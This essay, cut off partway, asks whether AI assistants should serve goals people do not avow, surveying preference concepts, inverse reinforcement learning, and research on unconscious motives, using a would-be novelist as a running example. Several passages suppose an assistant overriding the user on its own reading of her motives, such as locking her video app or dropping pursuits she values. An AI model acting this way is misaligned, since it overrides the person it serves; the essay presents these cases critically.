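# Should an AI pursue goals that people do not avow, and how could it infer them?

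## What does it mean to have a goal one does not avow?

An unavowed goal is a goal that shapes a person's behaviour but that they do not state as their own, whether or not they are aware of it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers study such goals. These goals now also matter in practice to people who design artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI assistant has to act on some understanding of what a person wants, and the person's words and actions may suggest different things.

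Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant that she wants to write a novel. Her evenings are free, but on nearly all of them she scrolls through short videos on her phone from about nine until bed, and she has written four pages. The assistant has access to her documents and her screen-time log.

Her evenings would look the same under four different explanations. She may want to write the novel, in which case the scrolling is a lapse. She may want rest after work, and just like to think she will write the novel one day. She may want other people to regard her as a writer, which she can get by talking about the book. Or she may be afraid of finding out that she writes badly, and scroll to avoid producing anything that could be judged. An assistant that assumed the scrolling was a lapse would lock the video app at nine. That would serve her poorly if she needs the rest, and if she is afraid of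 failing, it would take away her means of avoidance without easing the fear.

### Stated, revealed, latent and endorsed preferences

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes a goal as a summary of what someone is trying to achieve. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian walk up to a crossing does better to infer that the pedestrian wants to cross than to calculate where each leg movement will lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", whereas a desire concerns one thing at a time. So the woman can desire both the novel and the videos without contradiction, and the two desires conflict only when she has to choose between them at nine o'clock. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, often use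 these words loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of that literature, found "values", "goals" and "preferences" used interchangeably.

A stated preference is what a person says they want. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that such statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers. "I want to write a novel" could reflect any of these. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer.

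The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. Early economists largely explained decisions by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. A shopper who buys basket A when she could also afford basket B reveals a preference for A over B, and she is consistent if she never buys B when she could also afford A. Given enough consistent purchases, an economist can construct a numerical utility function that accounts for all of them. Economists kept the technique, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely declined to follow Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and the prevailing view today is that preferences are mental.

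The assumption then passed into computing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it in systems that learn goals from behaviour, in the training of AI models on human ratings, and in recommender systems. Many recommender systems offer people whatever they are most likely to engage with, as measured by data such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. By that measure, there is plenty of evidence that the woman with four pages prefers videos.

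There is something to be said for this. Choices cost time and money in a way that statements do not, and an assistant can observe them as they happen. But choices can also contradict each other. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, work through an example with numbers that fit the novelist closely. Suppose an evening's writing costs her 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of satisfaction the day after, and suppose she counts the present at full value and everything later at half. On Sunday, looking ahead to Tuesday, she halves both figures:

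−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

She would commit herself to writing. At nine on Tuesday the effort is immediate, so she halves only the satisfaction:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

The novelist does not write, but her actions can conflict with each other as well as with her words. If she installs a phone lock on Sunday and deletes it on Tuesday, her two choices reveal opposite preferences. Beshears and colleagues conclude that we cannot reliably infer such a person's true interests from revealed preferences without some further normative assumption.

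Choices also depend heavily on how someone else has arranged the options. Beshears and colleagues cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Changing the form is unlikely to have changed what half the employees thought about retirement. A video app that plays the next clip unless the viewer stops it also sets a default.

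A latent preference is one that an observer cannot see directly and must infer from words, choices or other evidence. The word "latent" suggests that the preference already exists, which may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gaps in a person's ranking: those with exactly one resolution, perhaps because the person has not reflected yet, those the person could resolve in several ways, and those that nothing resolves. If the woman has never considered whether she would rather finish a bad novel or no novel, the assistant's question may reveal a preference she already had, or it may lead her to form one.

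An endorsed preference is one a person would accept as their own after informed reflection, though philosophers disagree about how much reflection and information to require. It can differ from everything the person has said and done so far. Someone who says she wants to write a novel but watches videos instead might, after a month of honest thought, give up both and take up the piano.

### Four kinds of unavowed goal

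Some goals go unstated only because nobody thought to state them. Korinek and Balwit imagine Tim, who is getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone calls his boss instead of his brother, who is listed as "Jonathan". Tim certainly did not want to wake his boss, though he never said so. This is an unarticulated goal, one that a person accepts as soon as someone names it. Such goals raise little dispute, and getting them right is most of the practical skill of a good assistant.

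An unnoticed goal is one the person is unaware of. For example, a man volunteers for every weekend shift and believes he does it for the money, when he actually wants time away from home. Clear evidence of such goals is harder to find than examples. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), 1,396 people first reported how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The researchers had not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, yet these features were at least as strongly associated with the scores as the text measures they had designed for the seven qualities.

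Some of the preferences that these 1,396 people seem not to have noticed are probably ones they knew about but had not stated. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments did give length less weight in their scores, so some of them knew about that preference, but the survey had no question about it. Stated priorities also agreed with scores when Chen and colleagues measured a quality by how other participants perceived each model.

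A person who conceals a goal knows they have it but keeps it from others. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for an active form of this. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes definitions in which a private preference is what someone would express without social pressure, a public preference is what they convey to others, and falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. For example, a teacher who privately favours a new curriculum may go beyond staying silent by praising the old one to colleagues and arguing for it, so as not to make enemies.

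People can misrepresent their preferences through actions as well as words. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, considers someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows only that this person preferred rioting to not rioting, not that they wanted a new government, because staying on the sidelines may have been dangerous. An assistant that discounts what people say and trusts what they do has no protection against this. People may also misrepresent their preferences to the assistant itself. For example, a user who suspects that her employer reads the logs has reason to tell the assistant her public preferences rather than her private ones.

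A disowned goal is one that a person acts on but rejects as not truly theirs; psychologists call such an urge ego-dystonic. For example, a man might knowingly look through his former partner's photographs every night, yet hate doing it and be willing to pay to stop. Stated rejections should be treated with some caution, because people can say they reject a goal for social reasons. People often say "I waste so much time on my phone", but some of them don't want to stop.

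The four kinds overlap. A person may conceal a goal because they disown it, and an unnoticed goal, once someone points it out, turns into one the person either accepts or rejects. The underlying reason is that awareness and endorsement are separate questions. The novelist could be in any of these positions:

| | She would accept the goal | She would reject the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **She is aware of it** | She hopes for the money a bestseller brings and has no qualms about it, but tells friends she writes for love | She feels the pull of the videos every evening and wishes she did not |
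| **She is unaware of it** | The scrolling gives her two hours in which nobody needs anything from her, and she would defend them if she saw this | She keeps the book unwritten so that nobody can judge it, and would want to stop if she saw this |

An assistant should neither serve nor ignore a goal merely because she is unaware of it. People tend to assume that hidden motives are discreditable, but in the lower left cell, an assistant that locked the phone on that assumption would take away something she values and has not noticed. The upper right cell shows that she can also be aware of a goal that is not hers.

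### Reward functions and planners

AI researchers have put the same puzzle into a form that a program can work with. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it. A planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns what a person wants into what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

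p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy, meaning the full rule for what the person does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to run this backwards: the program observes the behaviour and infers the reward function.

Suppose that at nine o'clock writing has a reward of 0.6 for the novelist and scrolling 0.2, but she scrolls because her planner gives too much weight to whatever is easiest. She would also scroll if the rewards were reversed and her planner simply picked the larger one. An observer who sees only the scrolling cannot tell which combination of rewards and planner produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of her behaviour, together with a rule favouring simpler explanations, would not be enough. The observer also needs a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a mistake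 or a true preference that cannot come from behaviour alone. One candidate is that a choice she regrets the next morning was a mistake.

Many working systems rely on a premise about how people choose, usually that they choose what is best for them apart from random slips. Someone who wanted to spend her evenings writing, and scrolled only when she slipped, would still write on a fair number of them. On this premise, then, someone who scrolls every night seems to want to scroll.

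Her behaviour is the same whether we place her fear of writing badly in the reward function or in the planner, but the choice affects how an assistant might help her. If the fear is in the reward function, avoiding judgment is one of her goals, and a helpful assistant might respect it, whereas a fear in the planner is a bias that gets in the way of her novel, and the assistant might work around it.

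### Which goals count, and how anyone could know them

That choice depends partly on what the assistant ought to serve, which even a perfect record of the woman's life and thoughts would not settle. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that what people do or already believe does not establish what an AI should do, because people could be mistaken. He compares several possible targets, which would lead the assistant to act differently in her case. If it follows her instructions, it sends only the nine o'clock reminder she asked for. If it follows the intention behind them, it helps with the book. If it follows her revealed preferences, it finds her better videos. If it follows her informed preferences, it does whatever she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If it serves her well-being, it might have to send her to bed.

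*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough as a target, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that has narrowed to fit a person's circumstances. If a teacher once told the woman that she had no talent, she may have learned to want only the videos.

How anyone could know her goals is a separate question. Even if everyone agreed that only endorsed goals count, the assistant would still have to infer what she would endorse from one sentence about a novel, four pages and a screen-time log. It cannot do so without a normative assumption, so whoever builds the assistant has partly decided which goals count before it observes her.

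## How strong is the evidence that people have goals they are unaware of?

Two of the goals that might keep the novelist scrolling are her wish for two hours in which nobody needs her and her wish to avoid being judged. She may be unaware of both. Psychologists have looked for goals that people are unaware of since the 1950s, with mixed results.

To show that someone has a goal they are unaware of, researchers must show that the person doesn't report it even when they have no reason to hide it, and that it works like a goal. Someone pursuing a goal tries another route when the first is blocked, stops once they reach it, and tries less hard when it loses its value. Habits and reflexes mostly lack this flexibility. Most of the research bears on the first condition, and much less on the second.

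### Motives in picture stories

In the oldest method, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues showed people pictures of ambiguous social situations and asked them to write an imaginative story about each. Coders scored the stories by counting motivational themes. Researchers had built the scoring systems by arousing a motive in people and seeing how their stories changed. McClelland took the scores to measure implicit motives, which are lasting dispositions that work outside awareness and lead people to seek certain kinds of reward. Questionnaires measure explicit motives, the ones people attribute to themselves. Most of the research concerns three motives: achievement (pleasure in mastering hard tasks), affiliation (pleasure in close, friendly relationships) and power (pleasure in having an impact on others).

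If people knew their own motives well, the stories and the questionnaires should agree. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people and found a correlation of 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero. It was no higher in samples of older people, so people do not seem to discover their implicit motives with age. FAU's *New meta-analysis*, a note from the two researchers' laboratory, adds that selective publishing may have inflated even these small figures.

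Unreliable tests would also produce a low correlation, and *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* repeats the warning that they can hide a real overlap. Different tests of implicit motives also agree little with one another. Schultheiss (2021), in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that one of them, which asks people to judge statements about pictured characters as true or false, does not measure implicit motives. That may be right, but the evidence would then depend heavily on a single method. Köllner and Schultheiss compare their result with research on impulsivity, where questionnaires and laboratory tasks correlate at about 0.10. The reviewers of that research concluded that the two kinds of test should have different names, rather than that people have a second, hidden impulsiveness.

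The stronger evidence is that the story scores predict behaviour. McClelland argued that they predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, while questionnaires predict deliberate choices. A 1992 meta-analysis by William Spangler gave this some support for the achievement motive. Story scores predicted outcomes better when the task itself was the incentive, and questionnaires did better when the incentive was social. Scores that were only noise would predict nothing, so the stories probably pick up something that people leave out when they describe themselves.

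It is less clear whether that something is a goal. A disposition to enjoy influence is much more general than a goal, and knowing about it would not tell anyone what the novelist is trying to do at a particular time. Concealment could also explain the result for power. Köllner and Schultheiss expected this correlation to be the lowest of the three, because people are reluctant to admit that they like having power over others. Someone who scores high on the stories and low on the questionnaire may know about the motive and be concealing it.

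### Wrong reports of one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make a more sweeping case against self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it hadn't.

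In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all of the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, far more students said the pairs had influenced them than could actually have been influenced.

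Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, much as a stranger would, without looking inward at all. Their answers are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. If so, the novelist's account of her evenings is about as reliable as her neighbour's account of them.

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. Their evidence also does not directly support claims about hidden goals. The position of stockings on a table affected which pair shoppers chose, but nobody wanted a pair for its position. Shoppers could be unaware of this influence and still know that they wanted a good pair.

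Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments that bear more directly on motives, in which people's behaviour changed as if their feelings had changed. In one, people given only a weak reason for accepting a second round of electric shocks showed smaller skin responses and learned faster than people given a good reason, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. Most of these experiments found no significant difference in what people reported. Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers how closely reports and behaviour correlated across people. Only three could supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero. These results suggest that a motive can change without the person being able to say so, although small experiments often miss real differences in noisy self-ratings.

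A recent and larger study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), found that people were much more aware of how they make choices. In its first two experiments, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in the other. For choices between real films, the correlation was 0.57.

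People might have reported their weights accurately by observing their own choices, as Nisbett and Wilson would suggest. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. For homes, the participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films they explained five times as much. Decision scientists had expected much less accuracy. On average, 147 of them predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the housing studies, and only three predicted 0.80. People were less good at naming the method they had used to combine the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

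These results do not refute the stockings study. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes on the screen and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People may know the weight of the reasons in front of them and still miss a cause that nobody has pointed out. Chen and colleagues' raters, whose scores for AI answers correlated with length and formatting, may have missed such a cause. Morris and colleagues also measured how much people cared about a good kitchen but did not ask why they wanted one. Someone who wanted a good kitchen to impress guests, without realising that this was the reason, could have reported every weight correctly.

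### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen picture and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), participants spoke up about the swap on only 13% of those trials, and on most of the rest they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers have since reported similar results with sounds, tastes and smells, and with moral and political opinions.

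When an experimenter secretly swaps the option someone chose for one they rejected, the person may notice without mentioning it. Their silence therefore does not prove that they did not know what they had preferred a few seconds earlier. In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 41 people picked the more beautiful of two colour photographs in each of 30 rounds. In eight rounds, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph, and participants had to explain why they had chosen it. They objected to 56% of the switches. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants also identified 83% of the switches they had let pass, and wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other rounds. Their pupils had widened about as much at the switches they did not mention as at those they did.

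Ten participants never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. Picking out a switched pair afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed the switch at the time, because they could infer it from their own taste in photographs. But 30 of the 41 had described the switches before the researchers explained them.

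Some of the blindness is probably real. In a second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white faces, as in the original study, and afterwards picked out only 29% of the switches they had not mentioned. In a recent thesis, Vogel found that the effect persists even when people are told to watch for switches. But *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people were more likely to object when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so politeness or trust must account for part of the silence. People also catch more switches when they care about the subject. In earlier studies, children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the switches, and adults caught almost every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking.

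These experiments show that people can defend a choice they did not make, sometimes knowing they did not make it, but none of them found a hidden goal. When someone sincerely defends a face they did not choose, the simplest explanation is that they had only a weak preference between two strangers and no stronger hidden one.

### Unconscious goal priming

Goal priming seemed to offer the most direct evidence. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had just seen words such as "win" and "achieve" in a puzzle did better on later puzzles, and concluded that the words had activated a goal the students were unaware of. Bargh had earlier reported that words about old age made students walk more slowly. The size of such effects is measured by d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on a blog about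 the reliability of psychological research, gives d as 1.04 and 0.79 for the two walking studies, each with just 30 participants.

Those are very large effects for a few words. A 1998 study of the same comparison found an effect of only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant, and a better-known 2012 study also failed to reproduce the result. The 2001 study matters more here, because walking slowly is a stereotype and hardly a goal. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated it with 98 people and found no effect, with the averages differing in the opposite direction to the one predicted. They

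tried again with 66 people and a five-minute delay, which Bargh's group had said made the effect stronger, and still found no effect. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that paper as the only replication of the 2001 study.

Defenders of priming point to the literature as a whole. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, in *On Priming Action*, combined 352 effects of words connected to an action or goal and found an average d of about 0.35. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined more than 850 effects of many kinds of prime, from "achieve" to banknotes and religious words, and found 0.37. They concluded that the effect is real and robust. Their own estimates depend heavily on what one assumes about the studies that nobody published:

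| Estimate from Dai and colleagues | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All effects, no correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished effects only | 0.26 |
| Corrected for small studies reporting larger effects (milder method) | 0.29 |
| Corrected for small studies reporting larger effects (stricter method) | 0.15 |
| Assuming journals strongly favour significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Assuming journals strongly favour significant positive results | 0.03 |
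| Preregistered effects only | 0.02 |

The assumption that gives 0.03 seems at least as realistic as the one that gives 0.27, which Dai and colleagues prefer because some of the effects in their data are negative. A researcher who expects the word "achieve" to raise scores has little reason to publish a study in which it lowered them.

They also discount the preregistered effects, those from studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, because there are only 13 and most come from attempts to replicate earlier work, which may have differed from the originals in ways that mattered. This caution is fair, but the uncertainty range for those 13 effects, −0.20 to 0.24, excludes the headline figure of 0.37. Replication Index reports that Sotola (2022) reanalyzed priming research and estimated an expected replication rate of 12.4%.

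A separate problem is whether participants were unaware of what influenced them. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) reports that people could perceive the primes in 84% of the effects in Dai and colleagues' data. Only 38% of the effects came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed or guessed. A student who sees "win" and "achieve" in a puzzle and then tries harder may be consciously taking the words as a hint.

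One finding does look like evidence of a goal. When experimenters made the primed behaviour less valuable, the effect of words like "achieve" reversed, from 0.38 to −0.45. This sensitivity to value distinguishes a goal from a reflex. Primes such as money or God, which do not point to a particular action, showed no such change. But making the behaviour more valuable had no effect, and giving people a chance to satisfy the goal made no clear difference. About nine in ten of the studies did not manipulate value, so the reversal is based on a small part of the data.

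The surviving evidence suggests only that words and images people can see may influence behaviour slightly in some settings. Even a perfect replication of Bargh's experiment would involve a goal that an experimenter had planted a few minutes earlier. It would show that people can pursue a goal without being aware of it, but not which goals they had before the experiment.

### Self-deception as a way to deceive others

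In 1976, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested why people might have motives they are unaware of. People can gain by misleading others about what they want, and others gain by detecting the deception. Someone who knows they are lying may reveal it through nerves or hesitation. Someone who believes their own story will not show these signs of lying, so natural selection should favour people who keep some of their selfish motives out of awareness. William von Hippel and Trivers developed the argument in 2011, adding that a sincere person is spared the mental effort of maintaining a lie and that others punish an honest mistake less harshly than a deliberate deception.

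Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson applied this to everyday institutions in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue, for example, that people buy medical care partly to show that they care about one another. They cite a large American experiment in which people with free care used considerably more of it but did not become healthier on most measures.

Natural selection can favour a behaviour because of an effect that nobody pursues. People like cake because their ancestors needed calories, but they don't eat it with a hidden goal of storing energy for a famine. Similarly, extra medical care might signal concern without anyone aiming to signal it. People may also overestimate what medicine can do, or use more of it because it is free. To show that signalling is a goal, a researcher would have to change what people gain from it, for example by making sure that nobody could find out who had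 paid for the care, and see whether people then bought less.

The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran a test of roughly this form in 2019. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more confident about their own results, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. So beliefs about oneself do seem to respond to the reward for persuading others, as Trivers's argument requires. But the participants knew that they would be trying to persuade someone for money. They seem to have missed how that goal affected their judgment, so the experiment is better evidence for self-deception about facts than for hidden motives.

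### Is there anything hidden to find?

All of these researchers assume that there is a motive to be found, and that the question is whether its owner can see it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

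On average, both bets are worth about $3.85. Many people chose the first bet when they had to pick one, but then put a higher price on the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that a flaw in the experiments caused these reversals. In 1979 they ran their own version with controls meant to eliminate the reversals, but people still made them.

No single ranking of the two bets, even a hidden one, produces both answers. A common explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win, whereas people asked to choose between bets look more at the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to believe that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever the question brings to mind. Similarly, the novelist might rank the book first when asked what matters to her and the videos first when asked what she feels like doing, without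 either answer concealing the other.

People most plausibly invent preferences on the spot when a comparison is unfamiliar or difficult. The children who caught the wrong chocolate bar had not invented theirs that way. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues also weighed the attributes consistently enough over 100 choices for a model to recover the weights, but they made those choices in one sitting, so the result doesn't show that their preferences lasted longer than that.

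The psychologist Nick Chater goes much further, arguing in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that there is no hidden store of beliefs and motives. In his view, the mind improvises one thought at a time, and people seem consistent because each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones. If so, no hidden fact makes one of the four explanations of the novelist's evenings the true one. She could adopt any of them, and the one she adopted would shape what she did next.

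Chater relies partly on choice blindness, and that evidence is weaker now that many of the apparently blind participants turn out to have noticed the switch. The picture stories are also awkward for him, because they predict long-term patterns in behaviour that people do not report about themselves. Chater could answer that what people do sets a precedent whether or not they describe it, and that a lasting temperament is not the same as a stored desire. This seems a reasonable reply. On this view, an observer could predict the novelist's behaviour better than she can, but would not thereby have found out what she secretly wants.

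### Which unavowed goals have the best support?

The evidence is strongest for unarticulated goals, which people readily accept once someone names them. When Morris and colleagues listed the considerations and asked about each, most people could say fairly accurately what had mattered to them. The evidence is next strongest for concealed goals. Participants kept quiet about switched pictures that they had noticed, and reluctance to admit liking power may explain part of the gap between people's stories and their questionnaire answers.

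The evidence for unnoticed goals is weaker, and it supports broad dispositions better than specific aims. Someone may well enjoy influence more than they realise, but there is very little experimental evidence for the hidden purposes that people like to attribute to one another, such as leaving a book unwritten so that nobody can judge it. These experiments also provide little evidence about goals that people disown, because researchers rarely asked participants whether they accepted or rejected the motive.

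The novelist could still be scrolling to avoid being judged. Testing this would require a kind of evidence that few of these studies collected, such as whether she starts writing on evenings when she is certain nobody will ever read the pages.

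## When conscious and unconscious aims conflict, whose should an AI serve?

An assistant that had correctly inferred why the novelist scrolls would still have to decide what to do about it. If she sincerely wants to write, but an unconscious aim steers her away from being judged, helping with one aim may frustrate the other. Bloggers and AI researchers have argued about such cases since at least 2009, mostly in posts and comments, and mostly with thought experiments rather than data.

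### Two readings of weak will

Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia. The writer Scott Alexander compared two explanations of it in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). According to what he calls the Naive theory, a man who says he wants to stop drinking does want to stop, but some unconscious force makes him drink. According to the Cynic's theory, he wants to drink, and he says he wants to stop because it makes him look better.

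The economist Bryan Caplan takes the Cynic's view of much, perhaps most, talk about self-control. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because of his drinking, but who prefers the drink to them. The man can keep drinking whatever he says about it, but he has good reason to call himself a fool, because people pity a repentant drunk and recoil from one who says he likes whiskey better than his family.

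Alexander had once found this plausible, but it did not match his own experience. He never caught himself planning to fool people about wanting to study. He had also tried techniques to stop procrastinating without telling anyone, which would be pointless if he only wanted to impress people. A Cynic can reply, following Trivers's argument about self-deception, that such a person has fooled himself too.

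Once the Cynic says this, Alexander argues, the two theories describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind produces the words and the unconscious mind produces the drinking. The Naive theorist calls the wish to stop the real preference and the drinking interference, while the Cynic calls the wish to drink the real preference and the talk interference. Nothing the man does, says or feels could settle this, because the theories agree about all of it. Alexander points out that even the term "revealed preference" favors the Cynic's theory, since it implies that a purchase shows what words had hidden.

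This seems right about a drunk who is sincere. But Caplan's drunk may know what he prefers and be concealing it, and then the theories do disagree about the facts. A man who was only pretending would not secretly take a pill that cured him of wanting to drink. One commenter reported that he had sometimes let people think he wanted to study when he didn't, and had sometimes really tried to study and couldn't, and that the two felt different. So an assistant may need to find out whether someone is sincere before it asks which of his preferences is real.

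Inferring what people want from their behavior is harder than it looks. Few people used stickK, a website where users stake money on reaching a goal, and Caplan thought this supported his view. Alexander answered that whatever keeps someone from studying could also keep them from signing up. Caplan also argued that compulsive hand-washing is a preference, because the person would stop if someone held a gun to their head. One commenter replied that, by this reasoning, a person with a broken foot who could climb the stairs at gunpoint isn't really injured.

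Some aims only appear to conflict. Alexander describes a wealthy environmentalist who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her gas-guzzling car. A commenter pointed out that her car makes no noticeable difference to the environment but a tax on everyone would, so she could consistently want the tax and keep the car.

Alexander sides with the Naive theory, arguing that only conscious minds can reason, reflect on morality and have experiences. He has obsessive-compulsive disorder, which gives him urges such as closing a door eighty-two times, and he sees no reason to respect miswired brain circuits as he would respect a person. Robin Hanson objected that Alexander was using the conscious mind's own opinions as evidence of its superiority. Alexander replied that anyone could dismiss any belief this way, including the belief that creationists are wrong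 about evolution.

That fairly answers the charge of bias, but Hanson had also asked for a comparison. A list of foolish urges doesn't show that conscious minds do better unless it is compared with a list of the foolish things people do on conscious principle.

Siding with the conscious mind may not settle which aims to serve. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* presents the psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of weak will, in which the conflict is "limited warfare among successive selves". For example, an alcoholic moves to a town that sells no alcohol because he expects to want a drink later. The novelist similarly installs a phone lock on Sunday, then deletes it on Tuesday. She may be conscious of what she wants on both days, so an assistant serving her conscious aims would still have to choose between Sunday's and Tuesday's.

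### The number theorist who went into politics

Alexander's two theories start from a gap between what people say and what they do. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a mind that has an unavowed goal but no such gap. He offered it as a test for any proposal to extract a person's preferences and put them into a well-defined form, as an AI's designer might want to do.

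Dai's imaginary agent has two parts. The unconscious part has fixed goals (health, sex, status and power) but can't choose actions. The conscious part chooses them, seeking pleasure, avoiding pain and pursuing whatever other values it has at the time, without knowing where those values came from. The unconscious part influences these choices by delivering pleasure and pain, and by changing what the conscious part values for its own sake.

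Suppose this agent is a young man with a talent for mathematics. He could gain status as a mathematician, so the unconscious part gives him a passion for number theory. He works at it for years and says truthfully that he loves it for its own sake. Then his circumstances change, and he could gain more status in politics. The unconscious part replaces his passion with another, which he experiences as a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. If he gains power, his altruism may fade too, because it has served its purpose. He has not lied at any stage. Dai later said he had been thinking of Bertrand Russell.

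An assistant that compared this man's words with his actions would find no mismatch, because he said he wanted to do number theory and he did it. The only sign of the status goal is the timing of his conversions, which an observer would need years of records to notice. Dai asks whose preferences an AI should take from such a mind, and considers three answers.

An AI could serve the whole agent. The man's final goals would then be health, sex, status and power, and number theory would be a means to them, like a task that a program assigns to a subroutine. But the AI could then drop the mathematics as soon as it found a faster route to status, even though he cares about mathematics and would deny wanting status. Dai adds that only the conscious part of the agent is supposed to be conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally.

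The AI could serve the conscious part alone, but then its goal would depend on when it recorded his preferences. If it did so the day before the revelation, it would protect his mathematics for life, and if it did so the day after, it would run his election campaign. Dai thought this element of chance seemed wrong. A commenter disagreed, noting that people find many of the things they love by chance, including their romantic partners, and don't love them less when they think about it.

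Another commenter found a problem that is harder to dismiss. If an AI did this for a young boy, he would spend his life valuing sweets and video games and thinking that girls were icky. Most adults are glad to have outgrown such values, though the adults who say so have already changed. Someone who was glad to have grown up still defended the boy, saying that for the child of fifteen years earlier, the change had been "tantamount to death".

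Dai's last option was a compromise that treats the two parts as separate individuals. He attributed this to Hanson and admitted he did not really understand the reasons for it.

### Hanson's case for compromise

In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson compared the conscious mind to a company's public relations department. The department tells a high-minded story about what the company does, and can sometimes warn the boss that a plan will look bad, but profit drives most decisions. People who realise that they work this way can try to live up to their ideals, or admit that they care about them less than they thought. In Hanson's view, most people try harder, and mostly end up deceiving themselves further. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that hidden causes of his behaviour did not change which ideals he had chosen, and only meant that he had to enforce them.

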